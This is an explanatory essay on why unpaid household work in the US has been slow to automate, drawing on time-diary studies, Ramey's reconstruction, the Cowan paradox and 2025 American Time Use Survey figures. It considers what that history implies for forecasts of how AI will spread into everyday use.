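# Why Unpaid Household Work Has Been Slow to Automate, and What That Implies for Forecasts of AI Diffusion

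## What unpaid household work is and how its hours are counted

Unpaid household work is the cooking, cleaning, laundry, shopping, household management and care that people do for their own homes without pay, and that they could pay someone else to do. Economists call it home production. Even in a rich country like the UK, it takes up about 43 percent of the hours that working-age people, from 15 to 64, put into work and study of every kind (Lehdonvirta, Shi and colleagues, 2023, *The future(s) of unpaid work*). Appliances have been entering homes for more than a century and robots for about 25 years, yet people still do most of this work by hand. People who forecast the spread of artificial intelligence (AI) are interested in this history because it is long enough to show what happens after a useful machine appears.

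### Reid's test

The usual definition of unpaid household work goes back to the economist Margaret Reid, who in 1934 defined home production as unpaid activities that "might be replaced by market goods, or paid services" if income, market conditions and personal inclination allow. Ramey (2008) adopts this wording in *Time Spent in Home Production in the 20th Century*. Cooking counts because restaurants and ready meals exist, but sleeping doesn't, since nobody can sleep on another person's behalf. National statisticians prefer a 1977 restatement by Oli Hawrylyshyn, under which a hired third person must be able to do the job without changing its usefulness to the household. Payne adopts this version for the international accounting rules in *Recommendations for the effective measurement of unpaid household services*.

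An activity counts as work whether or not the person enjoys it, so someone who loves to cook is still working when they cook. Payne acknowledges that many people regard cooking or gardening as leisure, but keeps the rule because statisticians cannot observe satisfaction. Estimates also differ in which activities they include. Ramey leaves out gardening and playing with children to match the earliest studies, while the US Bureau of Economic Analysis (BEA) counts gardening. Ramey warns that small differences in classification could move the estimates by a couple of hours a week, which is about as much as hours per person changed over the whole twentieth century by Ramey's own figures.

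Unpaid household work is divided into care, which means looking after children and adults, and housework, which is everything else. Care fits the test less well than housework because a stranger can mop a floor as well as its owner can, but a stranger who reads a bedtime story arguably provides a different service than a parent does. Much care also consists of being on call. A parent who cooks while a toddler plays next door is also providing care, but may not think to mention it.

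### Why researchers use diaries

No employer logs these hours, so researchers have to rely on reports from the people who do the work. The simplest method is a recall question, such as how much time a person usually spends on housework in a week. The answers are inaccurate. Ramey cites studies in which people's estimates for all their weekly activities added up to between 187 and 250 hours, although a week has only 168.

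Kan (2006) explains why this happens in *Measuring Housework Participation*. Respondents and researchers may mean different things by housework. People remember their hours poorly, especially if their routine varies. Those who do two chores at once may count the time twice, and some adjust their answers to fit what they think a good wife or husband should report. Kan compared questionnaire answers with diaries from the same 632 men and 666 women in Britain and found a larger gap for people with dependent children. Men with traditional views of gender roles also tended to report more housework in the questionnaire than in their diaries, except those who did long hours of it. Because these errors are systematic, a larger sample does not cancel them out. But in a Danish study that Kan reviews, people reported less housework in answer to direct questions than in their diaries, and a Norwegian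 study found only modest differences.

A time diary is a survey in which people record what they did through a whole day, usually in slots of five to fifteen minutes. Keeping one takes much less mental arithmetic than estimating total hours from memory, and the entries have to fit into 24 hours. *A validation study of the Eurostat harmonised European time use study (HETUS)* (Harms, Gershuny and colleagues, 2019) compared diaries with photographs. Volunteers in Oxfordshire, nearly three-quarters of whom had been to university, kept a diary for a day while wearing a camera that took a picture every 20 to 30 seconds, and 131 of them returned both records in usable form. For eight of ten broad activities, including unpaid work, average times in the two records differed by less than 10 percent. Individual diaries were less exact, with significant differences in four of the ten activities. Diaries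 therefore measure group averages well but are less reliable for any single person.

The main American source is the American Time Use Survey, which the Census Bureau has run since 2003 for the Bureau of Labor Statistics (BLS). According to the BLS's *American Time Use Survey* (2026), staff take households that have just finished a separate labour survey, pick one person aged 15 or over at random from each, and telephone that person once. The interviewer goes through the previous day from 4 a.m. to 4 a.m., and coders sort each activity under 17 main headings. Half the sample reports on a weekend day to make the weekend figures reliable, and weighting then corrects for the extra weekend days. In 2025 about 6,100 people took part. They spent around two hours a day on what the BLS calls household activities, which include repairs, pets and the lawn but not shopping or caring for other people.

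Interviewers record only the main activity, so a person who watches television while the washing machine runs is recorded as watching television. The exception is childcare, which shows how much the rule matters. Adults living with a child under 13 spent 5.1 hours a day with a child in their care while doing something else. The 2025 results are also incomplete because a government shutdown stopped all interviews from 1 October to 12 November, and the agency used diaries from later weeks in place of the missing ones.

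### Missing from GDP

Gross domestic product (GDP) measures the value of everything an economy produces in a year, but it excludes nearly all unpaid household work. The BEA's *Household Production Economic Statistics* page explains that no market transaction records this work. The international standard, the System of National Accounts (SNA), excludes it for practical reasons and to keep the figures useful for economic policy. Goods that a household makes for itself do count, so GDP includes tomatoes from the garden but not the labour of turning them into soup. The rent that homeowners in effect pay themselves also counts, because otherwise countries with many tenants would look richer than countries with many owners. The 2025 SNA's *Measuring well-being* chapter keeps unpaid household services out of GDP and leaves them to supplementary accounts. When a family starts to pay a cleaner, GDP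 therefore rises even if the house is no cleaner than before.

*Introducing Expanded Indicators in the U.S. Household Production Economic Statistics*, a BEA working paper (Bridgman 2026), gives the latest official US estimate of the household production that GDP leaves out. In 2024, household production was 16 percent of an extended GDP that includes it, and the household entries in the paper's table add up to about $5.65 trillion. As a share of consumer spending it was 30 percent, partly because that measure includes the groceries in the value of a home-cooked meal, as the price of a restaurant meal does. Cooking accounted for 24 percent of the value added, cleaning and laundry for 19 percent, and care of children and adults together for about 15 percent.

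The method is simple enough to state in a line:

value added = R × K + W × L

Here L is hours of household work from time diaries, W a market wage, K the stock of durable goods such as cookers and cars, and R the yearly cost of using them. Bridgman assumes that households make no profit and face market prices. Nobody measures the output itself, such as clean shirts or fed children. A machine that halved the hours and left the home just as clean would therefore lower the measured value of household production. The $5.65 trillion is thus best read as the cost of the labour and equipment used. K excludes home computers because people also use them for leisure, so software that took over a family's paperwork would show up only as fewer hours.

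### From a working machine to hours saved

Anyone who predicts that machines will take over some of this work has to be right about four steps. The first is capability, or what a machine can do under stated conditions. The second is whether a company sells a product that ordinary households can buy. The third is adoption, the share of households that own or use the product. The fourth is hours saved, the fall in human time that can be traced to it. The dishwasher is a successful machine, but it has had trouble at every step.

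A dishwasher cleans plates and glasses well, but it does not clear the table, load itself or put anything back in the cupboard. Josephine Cochrane patented a working dishwasher in the United States in 1886 and sold it chiefly to hotels and restaurants; a machine for the ordinary kitchen took decades longer. Adoption then varied between countries with similar incomes and access to the same technology. Lehdonvirta and colleagues report that 41 percent of UK households owned a dishwasher in 2011, against 25 percent of Japanese households in 2014. They suggest smaller homes and the lower cost of women's labour in Japan as possible reasons, neither of which concerns how well the machine washes.

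Hours saved are the hardest to establish. If, for illustration, washing up by hand takes a household 40 minutes a day and loading and unloading a dishwasher takes 15, the machine saves its owner 25 minutes a day. Averaged over all households, that is about 10 minutes a day at the British rate of ownership and 6 at the Japanese rate. Ramey's margin for differences in classification is a couple of hours a week, or about 17 minutes a day, so the whole effect could be hidden in a long historical series. The American survey's questions, as the Bureau of Labor Statistics describes them, cover topics such as jobs, schooling and care but not appliances, so researchers who rely on that survey alone have to infer how appliances affect time spent on housework.

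Owners may also not bank the time. They may dirty more dishes, cook more elaborate meals, or wash clothes after one wearing. Ramey puts this possibility into a small model in which a household produces home goods C from equipment K and its own hours N:

C = [θK^ρ + (1 − θ)N^ρ]^(1/ρ)

The parameter θ sets the weight of equipment, and ρ fixes the elasticity of substitution, ε = 1/(1 − ρ), which measures how readily equipment replaces a person's time when their relative price changes. In this model the household devotes a constant share of its resources to home goods, so cheaper equipment cuts hours only if it reduces time's share of the total cost, which happens only when ε is above 1. If ε is exactly 1, hours stay the same, and if it is below 1, they rise because the household wants more home goods and each still takes someone's time. Standard theory is therefore compatible with Ramey's finding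 that American housewives' hours fell by only about six a week between 1900 and 1965 while appliances spread.

Bridgman's *Home Productivity* (2013) uses an earlier estimate of ρ = 0.19, which implies an elasticity ε of about 1.2. In Ramey's model, with costs initially split evenly between time and equipment, halving the price of equipment then cuts household hours by about 8 percent. This figure is rough, partly because Bridgman counts the house itself as equipment. It also applies to machines that need an operator. A robot that did a whole task with nobody present would change the model's formula rather than the price of equipment, so past elasticities might be a poor guide.

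### Why forecasters look at the home

A diffusion forecast predicts how the share of households or firms that use a technology will grow, from first product to general use. Forecasters commonly draw an S-shaped curve, and the simplest version needs three numbers:

share(t) = M / (1 + e^(−k(t − t₀)))

M is the ceiling, t₀ is the year in which use reaches half of M, and k is the speed of adoption. A curve fitted to British kitchens would have misled anyone who applied it to Japanese ones, mostly because the ceilings differed. Many forecasts of automation do not estimate such a curve. When Lehdonvirta and colleagues asked 65 AI experts about 17 domestic tasks, the experts predicted that, on average, 39 percent of the time spent on a task would be automatable within ten years. That is a forecast of what machines will be able to do, and it does not estimate whether people will buy them.

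Economically transformative AI is AI that raises economic growth, or replaces human labour, on a scale comparable to the industrial revolution. The definition concerns effects, so a system that could do every job would not meet it if nobody used it. AI could also replace a great deal of labour without adding much to growth, most clearly in the home. If robots did all the housework, people would do far less work, but GDP would rise by little more than the spending on buying and maintaining the robots, unless people used their free hours for paid work.

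Early forecasts mostly ignored the home. Carl Frey and Michael Osborne's much-cited 2013 estimate that 47 percent of US employment was at high risk of automation covered only paid jobs. Households are a useful test case because diaries and appliance records cover the same century, and nearly every home has the same chores. Bridgman (2013) estimates that output per hour of home production grew by 0.02 percent a year from 1978 to 2010, against 1.6 percent in the market economy, although a measure based on the cost of inputs will miss much of any gain in quality. This record is hard to apply to firms, because a company that ignores a cheaper method may lose customers, while households face no such pressure. If homes have been slow to automate because seeing and handling objects is hard for machines (Moravec's paradox), building sites and hospital wards should be slow too. If the reason is instead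 that nothing forces households to save time, firms may automate much faster.

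## 1900 to 1965: appliances spread while housework hours barely fell

In 1900, 98 percent of American households washed their clothes on a scrub board, according to Greenwood (2019). By the early 1950s, three homes in four had a washing machine and nine in ten had a refrigerator. These decades are a good test of whether household machines save time, because homes started with almost none. Yet according to the most careful reconstruction, women aged 18 to 64 did only about six fewer hours of unpaid household work a week in 1965 than in 1900, and men did about seven more.

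### How the machines spread

Most of the new appliances needed electricity. Cowan's *The "Industrial Revolution" in the Home* (1976) puts the share of dwellings with electricity at 24.3 percent in 1917 and 47.4 percent in 1920. The 1920 figure leaves out farms, so part of the apparent doubling comes from a change in what Cowan counts. Econlife's *Technology and the Gender Gap* (2014) reports that 35 percent of all families had electric lighting in 1920. Cowan's share reaches about four-fifths by 1930, but that figure almost certainly leaves out farms too, because only 3.2 percent of farms had electricity in 1925, according to Bunk's *Refrigerators and Women’s Empowerment*. The farm share rose to 90 percent by 1950, after a New Deal agency began lending farmers money for appliances.

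Running water spread in a similar way. Greenwood reports that 24 percent of houses had it in 1890, when the average household carried about 9,000 gallons of water a year by hand. Cowan cites a survey from the late 1920s in which 71 percent of urban families but only 33 percent of rural ones had a bathroom.

The table below shows the spread of three machines. The 1920 figures come from Econlife, and those for the end of the 1920s from the Oregon History Project. The 1941 figure for washing machines comes from Cowan's *Less Work For Mother?*, an article in the magazine Invention & Technology, and includes shared machines in apartment basements. For refrigerators in the 1940s, the source is a World Economic Forum report quoted in Streets.mn's *Chart of the Day* (2016). For 1953, the source is a printed table that pauluk (2004), a user of an electricians' forum, copied out.

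| Share of US homes with | 1920 | End of the 1920s | 1940s | 1953 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Washing machine | 8% | 20% | 52% | 76% |
| Vacuum cleaner | 9% | 28% | – | 59% |
| Mechanical refrigerator | 1% | – | over two-thirds | 89% |

Several of these figures are second-hand and could be off by a few points. Surveys of single towns can differ from the national figures by much more. For example, slightly more than half the households in Zanesville, Ohio, owned a vacuum cleaner in 1926, about twice the national share at the end of the decade.

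S-shaped diffusion curves drawn through the 1920 and 1953 figures, with a ceiling of 100 percent, imply that refrigerators took about 22 years to go from 10 to 90 percent of homes, washing machines about 40, and vacuum cleaners about 54. Two data points cannot test a curve, but the washer and vacuum cleaner curves come within six percentage points of the 92 percent that Pauluk's table gives for both appliances in 1971. Refrigerators had an advantage because 48 percent of families already had an icebox in 1920 and knew what cold storage was for. They also need no operator. Clothes dryers and dishwashers, which take over more of a chore once someone has loaded them, were in fewer than 4 percent of homes in 1953.

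### What housewives wrote in their diaries

Hours of housework are harder to estimate than appliance ownership, because nobody ran a nationally representative diary survey in the United States before 1965. The earlier evidence comes from studies that Congress funded under the Purnell Act of 1925. Researchers connected with the Department of Agriculture asked more than 3,000 housewives, many of them on farms, to record everything they did for seven days. Apart from two small samples that look misclassified, the studies' averages range from 47 to 56.5 hours a week, with a weighted mean of 51.9.

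In *Time Spent in Housework*, the sociologist Vanek (1974) compared these averages with the 1965 national survey and concluded that women without paid jobs spent as much time on housework as their counterparts had about 50 years earlier. Vanek also noticed, as at least five of the original researchers had, that women with electricity, plumbing and appliances worked as long as women without them.

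Critics replied that the early samples were unrepresentative. The economist Glen Cain suggested in 1984 that busy women might not have returned their diaries and that the farm families studied might have had fewer children than most. Ramey answers the first point with evidence that busy people are the most likely to take part in time-use surveys. Answering the second requires a calculation, and Ramey's reconstruction is largely an attempt to do it properly.

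Ramey started from a study of Oregon housewives that Maud Wilson carried out in the 1920s. The individual records no longer exist, but Wilson printed hundreds of tables that break the sample down by residence and by the number and ages of children. From these Ramey assembled 25 groups covering 442 housewives, and looked for the characteristics that predicted a group's average hours. Four survived:

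weekly hours = 44.1 + 1.9 × (number of children) + 16.9 (if the youngest is under one) + 6.9 (if the youngest is one to five) + 6.1 (if the woman had eight years of schooling or less)

Ramey then put national averages for 1900 and 1960 into this equation. In 1900 the average housewife had 1.94 children at home, 13 percent had a baby under one, 31 percent had a youngest child aged one to five, and 95 percent had no more than eight years of school. The equation gives 58 hours of housework a week for 1900 and 52.5 for 1960.

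Smaller families and fewer babies account for only about an hour and a half of the five-and-a-half-hour fall. Nearly four hours come from schooling, because the share of housewives with eight years of schooling or less dropped from 95 to 32 percent. The schooling effect is one of the less precise estimates in the equation (its standard error is 3.4 hours, more than half its size), and Ramey assumed the 95 percent figure for 1900 based on low high-school attendance. So even this modest decline is somewhat uncertain, and the true figure might well be closer to zero.

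One objection to the method is that it holds the equation fixed from 1900 to 1960 and lets only children and schooling vary, so appliances cannot change the estimated hours. Ramey offers three checks. The equation's estimate of 52.5 hours for 1960 is close to the 51.8 that married housewives recorded in the 1965 national survey. Conversely, an equation estimated on the 1965 diaries predicts 51.8 hours for Wilson's sample, whose actual average was 52.7. When Ramey added the share of homes with electricity and plumbing to the 1920s equation, its estimated effect was almost exactly zero, with a standard error of 1.8 hours. A saving of three hours is therefore possible, but a saving of ten is very unlikely.

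A study from Mississippi suggests the same. In 1943 Dorothy Dickins collected diaries from 80 white and 80 black homemakers in small towns. Both groups spent around 53 hours a week on home production, although most of the black families had no water supply in the house and only two of the 39 poorest had a kitchen sink. The two groups did not get the same results from those hours, however. Ramey suggests that poorer households kept smaller homes, cleaned less and ate a more monotonous diet with more ready-made food, so a family without machines might have gone without clean clothes.

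### Everyone else

Housewives were only about 30 percent of adults aged 18 to 64 in 1900, and there is less evidence on the other adults. For single women with jobs, Ramey relies mainly on a study from the early 1930s, in which secretaries, teachers and nurses reported about seven hours of housework a week. Nearly all of them lived with relatives or in boarding houses, where somebody else cooked and cleaned. By 1965 single women with jobs did 17 hours a week. The early figures for married women with jobs come from just 69 women in Rhode Island and 53 in a later study.

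Ramey's average for all women aged 18 to 64 fell from 46.8 hours of housework a week in 1900 to 40.9 in 1965, while men's average rose from 3.9 to 11.2. The average for all working-age adults rose slightly, from 24.7 hours to 26.5.

The men's figures may be unreliable. The 1920s figures of two to three hours a week come from records that wives kept for their husbands. Ramey found no earlier studies of men, so the 1920s number was carried back to 1900, and the years between the early 1930s and 1965 were interpolated. Still, the conclusion does not depend much on these figures. Doubling the hours of men with jobs in 1900 would raise the average for all working-age adults by 1.4 hours, and all of Ramey's adjustments to groups other than housewives would together raise it by 2.6. That is enough to turn a small rise since 1900 into a small fall, but not a large one.

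### Where the 42-hour fall came from

Many economists nevertheless believed that housework hours had fallen dramatically. They usually cited the economic historian Stanley Lebergott, who estimated in 1976 that housewives' weekly housework dropped by about 42 hours between 1900 and 1966. Ramey checked the original sources and found a mistake in his estimate.

One of Lebergott's sources was John Leeds's 1917 dissertation, which surveyed 60 Pennsylvania families. It reports that the whole household spent 102 hours a week on home production and, on the next page, that the housewife spent 56 hours. Servants and relatives did the other 46 hours of work. Lebergott treated the household's figures as the housewife's, so he estimated that housewives spent more than 40 hours a week just preparing food and clearing up.

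Adding servants' hours to unpaid work also counts them twice, because labour statistics already include them as paid work. Homes with servants also did far more housework in total. In the Department of Agriculture's diaries, highly educated urban households recorded 20 hours a week more than rural households. Three-quarters of those urban households had hired help, compared with a tenth of the rural ones. Leeds's families were comfortable too, with household spending of $1,575 a year against an urban average of $1,154 a few years later.

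Lebergott's other source was the writer Charlotte Perkins Gilman, whose 1904 book describes a housewife working twelve hours a day, six of them on food. Gilman made up these numbers for a hypothetical example. Ramey notes that Lebergott left out care of the family, so the two estimates are not exactly comparable, but care took far too little time to explain a gap of 36 hours.

Figures like Lebergott's are still used. Greenwood's book puts cooking, cleaning and laundry at 58 hours a week in 1900 and 18 in 1975. Greenwood also cites *Middletown*, a study by the sociologists Robert and Helen Lynd, in which 87 percent of the wives they interviewed in Muncie, Indiana, in 1924 reported doing four or more hours of housework a day. But the Lynds asked for estimates from memory. When researchers repeated their method in 1978, 48 percent of working-class wives reported four or more hours on a weekday.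 Ramey compared the 1978 answers with diaries from 1975, in which the share was 23 percent among women without a college degree.

Part of the disagreement is also about what to count as housework. The sociologist Daminger concludes in *Housewives rescued from washing-day drudgery* that the answer depends on the definition. Ramey's figures for housewives, all in households of about four people, support this.

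| Hours per week | Town housewives, 1920s | Housewives, 1965 |
|---|---|---|
| Food preparation | 19.9 | 16.5 |
| Care of the house | 9.3 | 9.5 |
| Care of clothing | 11.5 | 6.9 |
| Care of children and adults | 7.2 | 8.5 |
| Shopping, management, travel and other | 4.4 | 10.4 |
| Total | 52.4 | 51.8 |

Time spent on cooking, cleaning and clothing fell by almost eight hours in total, from 40.7 to 32.9, but time spent on care, shopping and travel grew by more than seven. The chores that appliances affect therefore took about a fifth less time than before, a much smaller saving than Lebergott's.

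The most direct challenge to Vanek is *Housework now takes much less time* (Gershuny and Harms, 2016), which analysed many of the original 1920s diaries, found in the US National Archives, together with modern ones, and rejected the claim that housework time had not declined. The diaries are a better source than the printed tables that Vanek and Ramey had to use. But the comparison covers 85 years of rural women's lives, and Ramey also finds a large fall in women's hours after 1965. A long-run decline is therefore compatible with very little change before 1965.

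### What the machines replaced

The economic historian Mokyr (2000), in *Why was there more Work for Mother?*, tried to explain why housework hours barely fell while appliances spread. This puzzle is now known as the Cowan paradox, after Cowan's 1983 book *More Work for Mother*. Some parts of Cowan's explanation are better supported than others.

The best supported part of the explanation concerns servants. The number of people in domestic service fell from 1.85 million in 1910 to 1.41 million in 1920, while the number of households grew from 20.3 to 24.4 million. Servants per thousand households dropped from 98.9 in 1900 to 58 in 1920, and immigration restrictions cut the supply further in the 1920s. In well-off homes, the vacuum cleaner arrived at about the time the maid left, and the wife took over the maid's work. Ramey estimates that servants supplied eight hours of work a week per household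 in 1900, averaged over all households, and one hour by 1950. One wife told the Lynds that "my labor-saving devices just about offset my lack of a maid". If her experience was typical, machines saved roughly seven hours a week per household, but housewives' diaries don't show the saving because servants had previously done that work.

Machines also replaced services that families used to buy. Laundresses and commercial laundries lost their customers to the home washing machine, because a single purchase looked cheaper than a weekly bill when the housewife's work was unpaid. This moved work from the market into the home, the opposite of what people usually expect from automation.

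Cowan also argues that industrial goods removed the household jobs of husbands and children, such as chopping wood, carrying water and beating rugs, but left the wife's jobs in place. Ramey's estimates offer little support for this argument in the appliance decades, since men's hours rose after the 1920s and children's stayed at roughly three to five a week. The argument may fit earlier decades better. If men spent an hour a day less on chopping wood and carrying water in 1920 than in 1900, Ramey's series would not show it, because it assumes that men did the same amount of household work in both years.

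Standards of cleanliness also rose. Early vacuum cleaners were heavy, and one home economist who measured a student's effort found that cleaning a carpet with one took more energy than using a stiff broom, though it got the carpet cleaner. Families had once dragged their rugs outside to clean them twice a year, but with a vacuum cleaner they cleaned them every week and sometimes every day. Many also moved from a small apartment to a house and had more floor to clean. Bathrooms spread quickly in the 1920s and added another room to keep spotless.

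The car created new housework. Before the First World War the iceman, the grocer, the butcher and the doctor came to the house. The Lynds counted 6,222 passenger cars in Muncie in 1923, where about 125 families had owned a horse and buggy in the 1890s. By 1930 the country had 26 million cars for 30 million households. Shops cut their deliveries, particularly during the Depression, and doctors found that they earned more by staying in their offices. Housewives then had to make the trips themselves. Cowan reports in her Invention & Technology article that she interrupted the writing five times to drive somewhere for her family. The diaries fit this explanation closely, since shopping, management and travel is the category that more than doubled.

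The decline in home nursing that Cowan describes should have reduced housework hours. Before vaccines and antibiotics, a case of measles could mean a month of nursing, and pneumonia could mean six months. That work largely disappeared, yet total hours still did not fall much, so other changes must have added a lot of work.

### Germs and the value of a clean house

Mokyr argues that housework hours stayed high because women came to believe that housework kept their families alive. This belief drew on three bodies of knowledge. Sanitary reformers in the nineteenth century used statistics to connect dirt with disease. From the 1860s germ theory explained the connection, and in 1882 Robert Koch identified the bacterium that causes tuberculosis, which many people had thought hereditary. Around the First World War, nutrition researchers traced rickets, pellagra and scurvy to diet. If illness came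 from germs on the floor or from a poor dinner, a mother could prevent it, and other people could blame her when she failed. Home economists taught this to millions, and soap advertisers had a commercial interest in spreading it.

Mokyr puts the idea into a standard model of how a person divides time between housework and leisure. She does housework up to the point where

(∂U/∂H) × (∂H/∂L) × (A − ε) + ∂U/∂L = ∂U/∂E

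U is her wellbeing, H her family's health, L her hours of housework and E her hours of leisure. The right-hand side is what another hour of leisure is worth to her. On the left, ∂U/∂H is how much she values health and ∂H/∂L is how much an hour of housework improves it. A is how well the best scientists of the day understand that effect, from 0 (not at all) to 1 (fully), and ε is how far her own beliefs lag behind. The last term on the left, ∂U/∂L, is how she feels about the work itself, and is negative if she dislikes it.

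When scientists learn more, A rises, and when teachers and advertisers spread that knowledge, ε falls. Both changes make an hour of housework seem more valuable, so the homemaker does more of it and takes less leisure. If A − ε rises above 1, which the model allows, she cleans more than her family's health requires. Appliances can also increase housework in the model, because a machine that makes a chore less unpleasant brings ∂U/∂L closer to zero.

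It is hard to judge how much of the paradox this explains. Mokyr concedes that a change in beliefs is difficult to tell apart from a change in taste. Mokyr also describes the triumph of the germ theory as largely complete by 1914, when few homes had a washing machine or a vacuum cleaner, so it would have raised hours before the appliances came. The theory can then explain why hours held up through the 1930s and 1940s only if poorer families were persuaded slowly or the later news about vitamins added to the work. The schooling effect in Ramey's equation also fits the theory poorly. Educated women presumably learned about germs first, yet in the 1920s they did about six hours less housework a week than women who had not gone to high school, though they may have been able to buy more ready-made goods.

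### The family wash

Machines changed laundry more than any other chore, and we can quantify most of these arguments using laundry as the example. In 1900 a woman carried water to the stove, heated it over wood or coal, scrubbed each piece on a board, rinsed it, wrung it out, hung it up, and ironed it with flatirons that she had to keep reheating. She did this once a week, usually on a Monday, and often left the ironing for Tuesday.

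The electric washers of the 1920s did little more than scrub the clothes. As Cowan explains in the 1976 article, the housewife still had to stand by to start and stop the machine, add the soap, sometimes attach the drain pipes, and feed the clothes through a wringer by hand. In 1938 Bendix introduced an automatic machine that ran through its own cycles and spun the clothes, but few families could afford one until after the Second World War.

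Greenwood describes one of the few experiments on the time appliances saved. In 1945 and 1946 researchers timed 12 farm wives doing laundry with and without electrical equipment, and reported one case, Mrs Verett's, in detail. Without electricity, a 38-pound load took her about four hours to wash and four and a half to iron. With an electric washer, dryer and iron and a heated water supply, a similar load took 41 minutes to wash and an hour and three-quarters to iron, a total saving of about 70 percent. She also walked about 660 feet instead of 6,300. Her old method already used a washing machine with a gas engine, so the saving over a scrub board would have been greater.

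Diary figures in Cowan's magazine article put average laundry time at 5.8 hours a week in 1925 and 6.2 in 1964. Ramey's figures for the care of clothing fall by more than four hours, but they include sewing and mending, and most of the drop probably came from people buying ready-made clothes.

These numbers are consistent only if families washed much more laundry. At Mrs Verett's old pace, 5.8 hours a week was enough for about 26 pounds. At her new pace, 6.2 hours was enough for about 97 pounds, nearly four times as much. This is a rough calculation from one woman's washday, and many families still had no dryer in 1964, which would make the increase smaller. Cowan gives a larger estimate, that by the 1980s the average housewife was washing about ten times as much, by weight, as her mother had.

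The extra washing came from several changes. Men gave up detachable collars and cuffs, so the whole shirt had to go in the wash. Housewives began changing both sheets every week instead of moving the top one to the bottom and adding a clean one. Teenagers changed their underwear daily instead of weekly. In the early 1960s, no-iron fabrics let families wash at home clothes they used to send to the cleaner. A woman with hot water and a machine could also wash whenever she liked, so the single washday disappeared. American washers now run about 300 loads a year each, or roughly six a week, according to Green Building Advisor's *All About Washing Machines*.

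When a family that had always sent its washing out bought a machine, the housewife's hours rose from the start. If a laundress had been doing a load like Mrs Verett's, the housewife now had about two and a half more hours of work a week.

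## 1965 to 2025: women's hours fell, men's rose, and economists disputed the cause

Women's housework finally fell after 1965, and three-quarters of the fall between then and 2005 came by 1975. In Ramey's series, women aged 18 to 64 did 40.9 hours of unpaid household work a week in 1965, 32.1 in 1975 and 29.3 in 2005. Men's hours rose from 11.2 in 1965 to 16.8 in 2005, which was about 13 hours more than in 1900.

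| Hours per week | 1965 | 1975 | 1985 | 2005 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Women 18–64 | 40.9 | 32.1 | 28.4 | 29.3 |
| – without a paid job | 51.6 | 40.3 | 36.0 | 39.1 |
| – with a paid job | 26.8 | 24.0 | 23.5 | 24.5 |
| Men 18–64 | 11.2 | 12.1 | 13.9 | 16.8 |
| Whole population, with children | 18.4 | 16.8 | 17.0 | 18.5 |

Across Americans of all ages, unpaid household work rose slightly, from an average of 16.4 hours a week in 1900 to 18.5 in 2005, despite a century of new appliances. This was partly because children do little housework, and the share of people under 18 fell from 40 to 25 percent. Hours per household fell by 38 percent, but the number of people in a household fell by 44 percent. Two people need a clean kitchen and a cooked dinner almost as much as four do, so some of the time machines saved probably went into running more and smaller homes.

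### Who cut their hours

In 1965 women with jobs did about half as much housework as women without them, so the average would have fallen as more women took jobs, even if hours within each group had stayed the same. Ramey's averages imply that 43 percent of women had jobs in 1965, 50 percent in 1975 and 67 percent in 2005. These shares are enough to separate the effect of rising employment from changes within each group.

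Women's move into jobs accounts for only about 1.5 hours of the 8.8-hour fall in their household work between 1965 and 1975. Cutbacks among women without jobs account for about 6 hours, and cutbacks among women with jobs for 1.3. Paid work therefore cannot have caused most of the early drop. After 1975, the move into jobs accounts for 2.6 hours of the further 2.8-hour fall.

Some of that drop reflects a change in who stayed at home, because fewer of these women were married by 1975. But married women without jobs also cut their hours by more than eight a week, and by seven after Ramey adjusted for their children and schooling. A change in survey method is an unlikely cause, because John Robinson was a key investigator on both surveys and tried to keep the categories comparable.

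Ramey and Francis (2009), in *A Century of Work and Leisure*, find the same order of events among women aged 25 to 54, using mostly the same diaries. From 1960 to 1980 their unpaid hours fell by almost ten a week while their paid hours rose by six. From 1980 to 2005 their paid hours rose by another six, but their unpaid hours fell by little more than one.

### The tasks that shrank

After the same adjustments, married women without jobs spent three fewer hours a week on laundry and care of clothes in 1975 than in 1965. They spent two fewer hours on cooking and washing up, and 1.6 fewer on shopping, household management and other tasks. Cleaning fell by only half an hour, and time spent on children did not change.

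Most homes had owned a washing machine and a vacuum cleaner for years by then. Ramey wonders whether frozen dinners, polyester and dishwashers did more to cut hours than those older machines, and also mentions the contraceptive pill and the women's movement. This conjecture fits the pattern of tasks. A shirt that needs no ironing removes a chore, whereas someone still has to load a washing machine. Shops sold cheap substitutes for ironing and cooking, but none for mopping floors.

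Dislike of the work explains less. In a 1985 survey that Ramey and Francis cite, people rated their enjoyment of activities from 0 to 10. Cooking scored 6.6, cleaning the house 4.9 and laundry 4.8. Although people enjoyed cleaning and laundry about equally, they cut their time on laundry far more between 1965 and 1975.

In *Measuring Trends in Leisure*, Aguiar and Hurst (2006) tracked housework from 1965 to 2003 among adults aged 21 to 65 who had not retired. After adjustment for age, education and whether people had a child, women's core housework (cooking, cleaning and laundry) fell by 10.1 hours a week and their shopping by 1.4 hours. Men added 1.4 hours of core housework and 2.9 hours of other chores, such as repairs, yard work and pet care. Men therefore took over about one in seven of the core hours women gave up, and nobody in the household took over the rest.

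In *Is Anyone Doing the Housework?* (2000), the sociologist Suzanne Bianchi and colleagues attribute about half of a 12-hour fall in women's weekly housework to more women having jobs, later marriage and fewer children. Aguiar and Hurst's adjustment explains only 1.5 hours of a 12.6-hour fall, probably because it leaves out employment and marriage. Both estimates leave several hours to be explained by better products, lower standards or new attitudes, and diaries don't show how much each contributed.

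### Who does what in 2025

The Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Time spent in detailed primary activities* breaks the 2025 survey down by task. The figures cover everyone aged 15 and over, including people who did none of the task on the day surveyed.

| | Men, minutes a day | Women, minutes a day | Men who did it that day | Women who did it that day |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Preparing food and drink | 25 | 41 | 55% | 68% |
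| Washing up, kitchen cleaning | 5 | 13 | 16% | 34% |
| Cleaning indoors | 12 | 27 | 16% | 31% |
| Laundry | 4 | 16 | 8% | 24% |
| Household management | 7 | 13 | 14% | 23% |
| Lawn and garden | 16 | 8 | 11% | 9% |
| Shopping and services | 37 | 46 | 37% | 43% |
| Care of people in the household | 22 | 37 | 19% | 25% |

Laundry is the most unequal of these tasks. Women do about four-fifths of it, mostly because they are three times as likely as men to do any on a given day. On days when they do laundry, women spend 67 minutes on it and men spend 52.

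In 2025, household activities, shopping and care, including care for people in other households, took women about 27 hours a week and men 19. Without pet care, play with children, and medical and beauty appointments, all of which Ramey leaves out, the totals are roughly 25 and 17. Ramey and Francis's comparable figures for people aged 14 and over in 2005 were 27.6 and 16.4. So women's hours appear to have fallen by another two or three a week in 20 years, while men's barely changed. The comparison is rough, because the 2025 totals still include gardening and some travel.

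An ageing population pushes these averages up. According to the Bureau of Labor Statistics, people aged 65 and over spent 2.7 hours a day on household activities in 2025, compared with 43 minutes for teenagers aged 15 to 19.

### Childcare

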